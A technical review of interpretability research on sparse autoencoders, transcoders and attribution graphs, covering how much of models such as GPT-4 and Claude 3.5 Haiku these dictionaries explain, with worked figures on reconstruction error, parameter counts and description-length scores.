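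Michaud and colleagues left open whether this happens in real dictionaries, but most of their evidence suggests it does not. When points varied in strength as well as in position on the curve, which they consider more realistic, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension. Crowding along curves should also produce many features with nearly identical directions, but they found few in Gemma 2's dictionaries. In their model, crowding requires frequencies to fall faster than 1/rank, so it would not occur under the assumption in the illustration above. Curvature may still affect dictionaries in other ways. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that the curved structure of a layer's activations predicts how its reconstruction improves with dictionary size.

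### Plausible features from untrained networks

A network that has learned nothing has no learned concepts for a dictionary to reveal. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Another language model then wrote a label for each of 100 sampled features and used the label to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature.

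In the larger models, the labels for random networks often scored about as well as those for trained ones. When the researchers gave the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, the scores fell almost to chance. One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. At every layer, the features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range.

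Heap and colleagues show that the number of well-labeled features can't be used as a count of learned concepts, because some of those features may reflect only the words in the text. They do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Anthropic's interventions on Claude 3 Sonnet are stronger evidence that features reflect learned concepts, since changing a feature changed the model's output in the way its label predicted. However, the researchers tested selected features, not a random sample from the millions in the dictionary.

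*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also lists SAEs among the methods that can give plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper argues that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

### Dictionaries in 2026

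Later work suggests that many of the silent features come from the training method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a different method left only 7% of features silent in a 16-million-feature dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that tripling the size of a standard dictionary for the model Qwen3-8B, from about 16,000 to 49,000 features, raised the silent share from 77.4% to 89.4%. The number of working features therefore rose only from about 3,700 to 5,200.

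A standard SAE's scoring of features favours tokens with large activations. When the researchers scored features by direction alone, the share of silent features in the smaller dictionary fell to 28.2%, leaving nearly 12,000 working features. They attribute the problem to the scoring rule rather than a lack of room. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models how the diversity of the training data and the size of the dictionary act together, counting repeated data as less useful than fresh data. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training method that reduces splitting and absorption. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that dictionaries still contain redundant features and features with several hidden meanings.

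Features with similar labels can also affect a model's output differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that responded to "green" when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes for colours in software, and inhibiting it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

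Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in ten groups of such lookalikes by how likely each was to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, the correct feature's average position was 0.457 when the model saw only the texts that activated each feature most. It improved to 0.355 with information about each feature's direct effects on output words and its connections to later features. A label based only on activating text is therefore often too short to show what a feature does.

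Even a single conversation can activate too many features to read. According to Anthropic's June 2026 update, short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the residual stream over each turn of conversation before training the SAE. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token turn yields 50,000 activations under the usual method and 100 under the new one. A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95% with the usual ones.

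## GPT-4: what dictionaries leave unexplained

Even if every feature in a dictionary had an accurate label, the labels would explain only the part of an activation that the dictionary reconstructs. The rest, called the reconstruction error, could be anything from noise to computation that the model depends on. In 2024, OpenAI measured this error for GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models.

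Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. For each token, their SAE keeps the k largest feature strengths and sets the others to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. This fixes the number of active features in advance, so the researchers could vary the size of the dictionary without changing that number.

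### The error that remains in larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained a series of smaller dictionaries for GPT-4 until they stopped improving, then fitted a formula to the errors. They measured error relative to a guess that always gives the average activation, so 0% is a perfect reconstruction and 100% is no better than that guess. For a dictionary of n features with 32 active per token, their fit works out to

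error ≈ 1.49 / n^0.163 + 0.199

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the constant stays. It is slightly smaller when more features are active.

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

Only the first row is close to the sizes used for the fit. The team left out the 16-million-feature dictionary because they lacked the computing power to train it until it stopped improving.

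The constant surprised the researchers, because a large enough dictionary can rebuild any activation perfectly by giving every possible activation its own direction and using one feature at a time. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, since it would only list activations. But because one is possible, the constant can't hold for dictionaries of every size, though including it substantially improved the fit over the range tested.

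Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones resemble random noise. They trained SAEs on noise and found that the error fell in proportion to 1/n^0.04, where n is the dictionary size, compared with about 1/n^0.26 for activations of the same length from GPT-2 Small. At these rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as large for GPT-2 Small and 33 million times as large for noise. As the dictionary grew, the error for a mixture would fall at first and then almost stop falling.

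A larger dictionary also makes each token's description longer. Specifying which 32 features are active takes about 650 bits with a dictionary of 16.8 million features, and about 840 bits with a billion. Gao and colleagues warn that this makes it unfair to compare errors across dictionary sizes. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

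### Putting the rebuilt activations back

An error of 30% doesn't show how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. To find out, researchers replace the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions while the model runs, and measure how much the loss rises. This test is demanding in the residual stream, because everything the earlier layers contributed has to pass through the dictionary.

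With the 16-million-feature dictionary in place, GPT-4's loss rose to the level that Gao and colleagues would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On the usual score, called loss recovered, the same dictionary got 98.2%. That score is

(loss with zeros − loss with the dictionary) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "loss with zeros" means the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. This destroys the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

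Suppose a model's loss is 2.6 bits per token, and replacing its activations with zeros raises the loss to 15.6 bits, the same as guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. Suppose also that training with ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.2 bits.

| Loss with the dictionary | Loss recovered | Compute for a model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 bits | 98.5% | a tenth |
| 3.0 bits | 96.9% | a hundredth |
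| 3.2 bits | 95.4% | a thousandth |

The scores differ by about three percentage points, while the equivalent compute differs by a factor of 100.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2024 that many people outside the field had missed this. He estimated that most dictionaries reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with 1–10% of the compute, or even less. He based the estimate on published curves relating compute to loss, but found most papers' scores hard to convert into compute. The GPT-4 result was the best he knew of. Studying a whole circuit means inserting dictionaries at several layers, which could degrade the model further.

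Leo Gao, the GPT-4 study's lead author, largely agreed and called the comparison with zeros misleading. He added that a dictionary needs explanations of exactly when each feature is active, and that progress means improving on both counts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the point was true but easy to overlook. He noted that the right curve for a given model is hard to find, and preferred to report the plain rise in loss. He also guessed that dictionaries could be useful despite raising the loss, and wanted to judge them by their performance on practical tasks.

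The compute measure is more informative than loss recovered, but it doesn't show the share of the model that a dictionary explains. As Bushnaq pointed out, a dictionary that captured only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features might raise the loss by a fraction of a bit. Most predictions are easy, and a small part of a large model may be enough to get them right.

Even a dictionary that left the loss unchanged could contain features that nobody understands. Gao and colleagues say that many features in GPT-4's dictionary were not yet clearly about one thing. Labels can also be too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every such case, but it also predicts activity wherever else the word appears.

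To measure both kinds of loss together, they automatically generated short word patterns to explain GPT-2 Small's features. They then rebuilt the activations using these patterns in place of the real feature strengths. The model did better than it would have with an explanation of only the effects of neighbouring token pairs. That is a weak baseline, but the patterns were also deliberately simple.

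### What the error is made of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is predictable, so it is not entirely random. They studied public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. To predict the dictionary's error from each activation, they fitted weighted sums on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

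Weighted sums predicted the size of the error well, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variance. They accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error itself, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Larger dictionaries did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. To interpret them, they treat the whole error as a sum:

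error = features missing from the dictionary + dense structure + mistakes made by the SAE

Dense structure means anything that isn't a sum of a few directions. Missing features should show up mainly in the linear part. If an activation contains 3 units of a direction that the dictionary lacks, at right angles to everything the dictionary has, the error includes exactly those 3 units, and a weighted sum can recover them. An SAE's own mistakes can instead grow with a feature's strength and then vanish, which no weighted sum can match. For example, if a feature has a threshold of 0.5, a true strength of 0.4 produces an error of 0.4, while a true strength of 0.6 may produce none.

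They checked this on artificial activations in which they knew every feature, which they made by passing an SAE's reconstructions through the same SAE again. Their estimates of dense structure and of the SAE's errors had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added. The method failed on activations made from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged like those in the test.

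In one middle layer of each Gemma model, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. In the 9B model, this held for dictionaries from 16,000 to about a million features. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. The middle-layer results suggest that larger dictionaries find missing features but don't reduce another source of error.

The two parts differed less in other tests. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the nonlinear error and 54% when trained on the linear error, and the features from the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's performance roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't noise without effect on the model. A slower but better search for feature strengths, using the same dictionary, reduced the total error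 by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

### Is the error worse than random?

Wes Gurnee tested whether a dictionary's errors disrupt the model more than random errors of the same size. He took dictionaries of about 25,000 features for GPT-2 Small's residual stream and ran the model on 2 million tokens. He replaced the original activation with either the dictionary's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. He used KL divergence to measure how much each replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities.

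The rebuilt activations changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For dictionaries trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Errors at many tokens might have added up, so Gurnee also replaced the activation of a single token. In the residual stream, the effect was still more than twice that of a random point, though it varied widely. Many rebuilt activations had about the same effect as a random point, and many others had a far larger one.

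Gurnee's result depends on what counts as a random change. Engels and colleagues report that in two later studies the gap disappeared when researchers moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in an arbitrary direction. Most arbitrary directions probably matter little to the model's computation, whereas real activations differ in ways that the model uses. Gurnee's finding therefore suggests that the dictionary's errors lie along directions that matter, but the errors are not unusually harmful compared with other changes along such directions.

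### Rare features, curves or no short description

Researchers disagree about what the remaining error implies about the network. If it consists mainly of rare features, it should keep falling toward zero as dictionaries grow. In the mathematical model of Michaud and colleagues, the error from separate features falls in proportion to 1/N^α for a dictionary of N features, where α depends on how quickly features become rarer. Nobody has measured α directly, but Michaud and colleagues speculatively use two published rates at which language models improve with size, 0.07 and 0.34, as a guide. At those rates, a dictionary ten times as large would remove 15% or 54% of the error. At the slower rate, the curve could easily be mistaken for one that levels off at a constant.

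Another possibility is that some of the structure is curved, like the circles on which models represent numbers. If so, the error should level off as the dictionary grows, and sooner where the activations are more curved. A dictionary that could list a whole curve as one item might remove the error without becoming much longer.

The least hopeful reading is that part of the computation has no short description in any vocabulary, so each further reduction in error would require adding many items to the description. Rare features could lead to much the same result, since a list of a billion of them would be faithful but far too long to read.

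Some of the error may also come from the SAE, and we can learn little about the network from that part. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, an early discussion of the problem, lists poor training and too few active features as possible causes, alongside dense structure and wrong basic assumptions.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports a role for rare features. It compared general dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. On that text, the specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linear, as one would expect if the general dictionaries had too few features to cover medical concepts. But the nonlinear part of the error remained, and specialising doesn't shorten the full list of features, because every other subject would need its own dictionary.

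A growing feature count doesn't by itself show that a dictionary is finding rare features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on networks with only 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple tasks, so the number of meaningful features was limited. The feature count levelled off as the dictionaries grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept rising because the SAE was splitting features it had already found.

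Evidence also suggests that training methods account for some of the damage. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. They raised the loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs with the same number of active features. In one case, a standard SAE used 593 features for a single direction that varied a lot but barely affected the output, while an SAE trained partly on outputs used two. However, SAEs trained only on outputs learned different features in each run and could produce the right output through different steps from the model's, so they may represent its computation less faithfully despite the lower loss.

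The apparent floor on unexplained variance comes partly from the limit on how many features can be active for each token. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* fits a similar formula to dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 features active per token, the formula predicts that even an unlimited dictionary would leave 24% of the variance unexplained, close to the 20% from GPT-4's formula. But another SAE, with only 32,000 features but about 100 active per token, left slightly less than 24% unexplained.

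*The Geometric Wall* gives the most direct evidence that curvature contributes to the error SAEs leave. It tested them on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and number of dimensions varied independently. SAEs rebuilt the flat surfaces almost perfectly. On the others, curvature was the best predictor of the error left by the largest dictionary, while the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew. Sums of a few directions form a flat patch, which touches a curved surface at one point and leaves a gap further away.

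In the Gemma 2 models, only six layers had dictionaries of enough different sizes to estimate a constant. Within each model, the layers with more curved activations had higher constants. This fits the explanation, but six layers is a small sample. The researchers leave open whether the error would persist in a dictionary of unlimited size.

Curvature is now a more plausible cause of the error, and missing features clearly account for some of it. Neither result rules out that some of the error comes from computation with no short description. However, all these experiments used dictionaries of straight directions, so error that these dictionaries cannot remove is evidence against that format and only weak evidence that every other format would fail.

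## Claude 3.5 Haiku: explanations with more parts than the network

A dictionary describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model gets from there to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between features and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the year before. An explanation of a single answer can fit on a page, but it uses features from a dictionary of 30 million, and such dictionaries can have many more parameters than the model they describe.

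### Replacing neurons with features

An SAE only rebuilds the activation it receives. A transcoder instead takes what enters an MLP block and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At layer 3, for example,

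MLP output ≈ D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁ lists the strengths of the features that read layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions that those features add at layer 3. As with an SAE, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, of which 235 are active on an average token.

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions, keep the original attention heads, and call the result a replacement model. They tested this with an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features. They chose prompts on which the original model's top prediction was right but had a probability below 80%, which left out the easiest tokens. The replacement model had the same top prediction on 50% of these prompts. Errors at each layer feed into the next, so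 they can build up.

The 50% figure applies only to the research model. Its transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, so there is no reason to expect closer agreement for Haiku.

The stand-in's output differs from the original's too often for it to reliably explain any particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. This model adds the transcoder's errors back as fixed corrections and copies the original's attention patterns, which makes its output match the original's exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are accurate, because the corrections would produce it even if the transcoder had no features.

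### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers draw the local replacement model's computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the most likely outputs. Each connection has a strength:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

With attention fixed, the effects on a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning step estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and removes the least influential nodes. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the connections.

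*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or it could first identify the state. The researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand to make a simpler graph. In this graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. These and the Texas features then promote "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

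The researchers tested this account on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce.

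In these interventions, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their usual values to change an answer, because setting them to zero, as in an ordinary ablation, had too little effect. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They say that even in these cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The diagrams leave out many features with obvious but necessary roles, such as recognising that a prompt is about mathematics.

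Ameisen and colleagues show how completeness changes with the size of the graph for one prompt, in which a model completes the acronym of an invented organisation. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance, that doesn't come from error nodes or pruned nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 58% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 236 | 87% |

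The first 28 extra nodes add 12 percentage points, and the last 99 add 4. Pruning removes the least influential nodes first, so returns would diminish in almost any network, with or without a long tail of small mechanisms.

Attention is a larger gap, because the graphs treat it as fixed and do not explain it. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Error nodes can also hide important steps. The researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. They could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

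When researchers don't find a feature, it is hard to know why. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes activates features for the word that will end it. After a first line ending in "grab it", these included features for "rabbit", and changing them changed the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

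The graph's steps can also differ from those of the original model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues then made matching changes inside the original model and the local replacement model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over more layers. The largest transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better.

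Cross-layer features also risk skipping steps in the computation. On a prompt about the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides any real computation along the chain. Researchers later found that, in a toy network whose circuit they knew, a cross-layer transcoder turned a deep circuit into a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour, and that the usual sparsity penalties could encourage this.

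### Retracing a known mechanism

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since collaborated to replicate and extend circuit tracing, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is especially useful here because other researchers had already partly worked out the mechanism by studying neurons. The mechanism lets GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, researchers found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

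Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, an average of 79 of which were active on each token. Its token accuracy was 59%, in line with Anthropic's results. Goodfire built a graph for the sentence about 1711, selected its most influential features and tested them with other starting years.

Many features clearly concerned larger numbers, but they divided up the task differently from the neurons. One of the most influential mainly promoted years after 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One promoted small numbers, although the task calls for larger ones. Another promoted even years after odd ones, and was also active just before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

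Goodfire describes the result as somewhat less clean than the neuron account, with some features resembling special-case lookups. If each range of starting years needs its own features, an explanation of a simple comparison becomes a long list. The length of an explanation therefore depends partly on the tool, and some narrow rules may come from the transcoder instead of the network. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Goodfire selected features using one sentence, while the earlier study combined many. Combining prompts might have removed some of the irrelevant features.

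### Counting the parameters

Each feature in an SAE needs one list of numbers to detect it and another to write it back. For activations of width w and a dictionary of n features, that makes about

2 × w × n parameters

Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, a width of 2,304 and about 2.6 billion parameters. Giving each layer its own SAE with 65,536 features takes 2 × 2,304 × 65,536 × 26, or about 7.9 billion parameters, three times as many as the model has. At roughly 21,700 features per layer, the SAEs and the model have the same number of parameters.

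Researchers release dictionaries on this scale. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published SAEs for selected layers of Gemma 2 27B and for every layer of the 2B and 9B models, with separate SAEs for the parts within each of those layers. Gemma Scope 2 combines SAEs and transcoders and covers all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

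Cross-layer transcoders are even larger, because each feature needs a separate list for every layer it writes to. In a 26-layer model, a feature needs an average of 13.5 lists for writing, plus one for reading.

| Dictionary | Model | Dictionary parameters | Multiple of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, 16,384 features per layer | Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 billion | 0.8 |
| SAEs, 65,536 features per layer | Gemma 2 2B | 7.9 billion | 3 |
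| The same, plus SAEs for each layer's attention and MLP outputs | Gemma 2 2B | about 23 billion | 9 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million features in total | Gemma 2 2B | 67 billion | 26 |
| Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder | GPT-2 Small | 3.4 billion | 27 |

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't work out how large its transcoder is relative to the model. A layer of a standard transformer of width w has roughly 12w² weights, so an SAE with more than about 6w features has more weights than the layer it explains. An SAE with a fixed number of features is therefore smaller relative to its layer in a wider model. But OpenAI found in its work on GPT-4 that larger models need more features to reach the same error, so this advantage may not last as models grow.

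These counts show that a full dictionary of this size does not compress the weights, though its features may still be right. A description with more adjustable numbers than the network can reproduce the network's activations in many ways, including ways the network doesn't use. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence that the features are right, and interventions such as the swap from Texas to California matter more.

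### Explaining one prompt or all of them

A mathematical result helps explain why one answer can have a short explanation when the whole model does not. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines the complexity of a model as the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Any explanation shorter than that must differ from the model on some input. Rao then compares global explanations, which have to cover every input, with local ones, which only have to cover inputs near a chosen example. For any limit on length,

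average error of the best local explanations ≤ worst error of the best global explanation

This follows because a global explanation also works near each example, while a local one can ignore everything else.

Describing a model's output for all inputs can take far more values than describing it near one example. Suppose a model takes six numbers between 0 and 1, and its output can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance between inputs. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the output at one example is accurate enough for every input within a distance of 0.1. Covering all inputs with a grid of that spacing takes about a million values, and each extra input number multiplies the total by ten. A model with more structure may have a much shorter global description.

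Rao also states that local explanations stay short for larger neighbourhoods, where a single value is no longer accurate enough. But the argument for this case counts only the program that finds the right part of the neighbourhood, not the table of values the program needs, so the result is secure only for small neighbourhoods.

Even there, the local explanation in the proof is just a constant, equivalent to "the answer is Austin", which is short and accurate but explains nothing. An attribution graph is more useful because it shows intermediate steps and predicts what happens if someone changes them.

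The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens. At 235 active features per token, it activates about 2,350 of the dictionary's 30 million features. After pruning, a few hundred nodes might remain. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, an experienced person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, although tests can take longer. At that rate, understanding a thousand prompts would take at least a thousand hours unless findings from one graph carry over to others.

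Some features can be reused across prompts. Swapping in features from the Oakland prompt worked on the Dallas prompt, and features for adding certain digits are also active in texts without explicit sums. Other features are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder may make each graph more complete but its parts less reusable.

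A global explanation would also need the connections between features, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs. All the features share the residual stream, so even features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. In the research model, a substantial share of the strongest positive weights linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable set of global connections for two-digit addition by leaving out features that are rarely active during addition. Elsewhere they mostly found the connections hard to understand. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

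### Scoring a dictionary in bits

Description length offers a way to weigh the size of a dictionary against the number of features it uses on each input. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each token, the sender has to name the active features and give their strengths, which takes at most about

k × (B + log₂ n) bits

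where k is the number of active features, n is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each strength. For an SAE on GPT-2 Small with k = 65, n = 25,000 and B = 7, this comes to about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although the SAE's version loses 7% of the variance.

The same formula gives roughly 7,500 bits per token for a 30-million-feature transcoder with 235 active features, or 75,000 bits (about nine kilobytes) for a ten-token prompt. This total covers every layer.

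Doubling the number of features in the dictionary adds one bit per active feature, so the formula penalises larger dictionaries only slightly. A dictionary for GPT-2 Small with a thousand times as many features would score better than the original if it used 44 active features per token instead of 65.

The extreme case is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry is active for any given text. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this dictionary needs 13,993 bits per token, but they multiply two quantities that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, only 43% more than the SAE needs. The dictionary also loses no information and needs far fewer bits than sending the activations directly.

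The absurd dictionary scores so well because the score leaves out the dictionary's length. The researchers treat this length as a one-time addition that becomes negligible over enough text, which is reasonable for the real SAE. At 8 bits per number, the SAE's directions take about 154 million bits, and the code saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. The number of entries in the absurd dictionary has 602 digits, so no amount of text could save enough bits to offset its length.

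A more exact version of the score uses how often each feature is active, and can discourage needless splitting. Suppose two concepts are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one feature for each concept, or three features that are never active together, one for the first concept only, one for the second only, and one for both. A sparsity penalty is always lower with three features. But if the concepts occur independently, two features take 0.938 bits per input and three take 0.954. If the concepts appear together 8% of the time, three features take only 0.685 bits, so a separate feature for the combination is worthwhile.

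Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Features in the widest SAE looked like whole digits, while those in the narrowest looked like small fragments. Features in the SAE with the shortest description looked like pen strokes, which several digits could share. This is encouraging, but strokes in small images are much easier to recognise than concepts in a language model. The score also doesn't measure how long an accurate label for each feature would have to be, or how features at one layer produce those at the next.

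### Extending the score to whole networks

Gauderis and colleagues include both the parts of a network and the way they fit together. Their compositional description length is

L = L(wiring) + sum of L(each part) + L(interpretation)

The first two terms describe the network after researchers have divided it into parts. The last term is the length of the description needed to tell a particular reader what the parts mean. The total is provably an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

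A small linear classifier illustrates the first two terms. It identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input numbers. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each part or connection takes 16. As a single block of 256 weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into three parts, two of which use a shared intermediate result, reduces this to 1,824. The colour part doesn't need the shared result, so removing that connection and its eight weights reduces the total to 1,744 bits and separates the colour computation from the animal computation.

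Merging the animal path's two linear steps into one gives a still shorter description, at 1,136 bits by the same count. Researchers can use the score to rank the divisions they propose, but it doesn't guarantee that they have found the best one.

A new division improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the network as it adds to the interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Compression would then always improve the explanation, but only if the code matches what people find easy. They have not tested the framework on a trained network or measured the interpretation term.

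Circuit tracing does the opposite, adding bits to the description in the hope of making it easier to interpret. At 8 bits per number, the 67-billion-parameter transcoder for Gemma 2 2B takes about 530 billion bits, compared with 21 billion for the whole model. To be a better global explanation than the model's own weights, it would have to reduce the interpretation term by more than 500 billion bits, or over 60 gigabytes of plain text. An explanation of the model's computation on one prompt needs only the features active on that prompt and the connections between them, so it can be worthwhile even if the full transcoder is not.

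## Networks described through their weights

Explaining a network with transcoders requires building a second network, often larger than the first. Researchers looking for shorter explanations have also worked directly with the weights. Some split a trained network's weights into parts, hoping that the network uses only a few parts to process each input. Others train networks in which most weights are zero, so that there are few connections to interpret.

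### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and try to split it into parts, which are lists of the same length that add up to the original. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, the weights that hold this fact may lie in many neurons across several layers, but Braun and colleagues expect them to form a single part. Removing that part should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

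The method has three aims. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple.

Simplicity here means low rank. A rank-one matrix measures how strongly one pattern is present in its input and outputs a second pattern scaled by that strength. In a network 768 numbers wide with 3,072 neurons per layer, a 768-by-3,072 weight matrix has about 2.4 million entries. A rank-one matrix of the same shape can be described with 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, and a rank-r matrix with r times as many.

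The aims together express a description length. For one input, the count of numbers needed is roughly

sum of rank × (rows + columns), over every matrix in every part that the input needs

The second aim shortens this sum by reducing the number of parts, and the third by making each part smaller. Without the third aim, the whole network could count as one part that every input needs. The first aim ties the parts to the network's actual weights but doesn't shorten the sum.

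During training, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It keeps a preset number of the most influential parts and adjusts them to reproduce the output on their own. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors, but was impractical for much larger networks. Each part was as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts took a thousand times the network's memory. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings.

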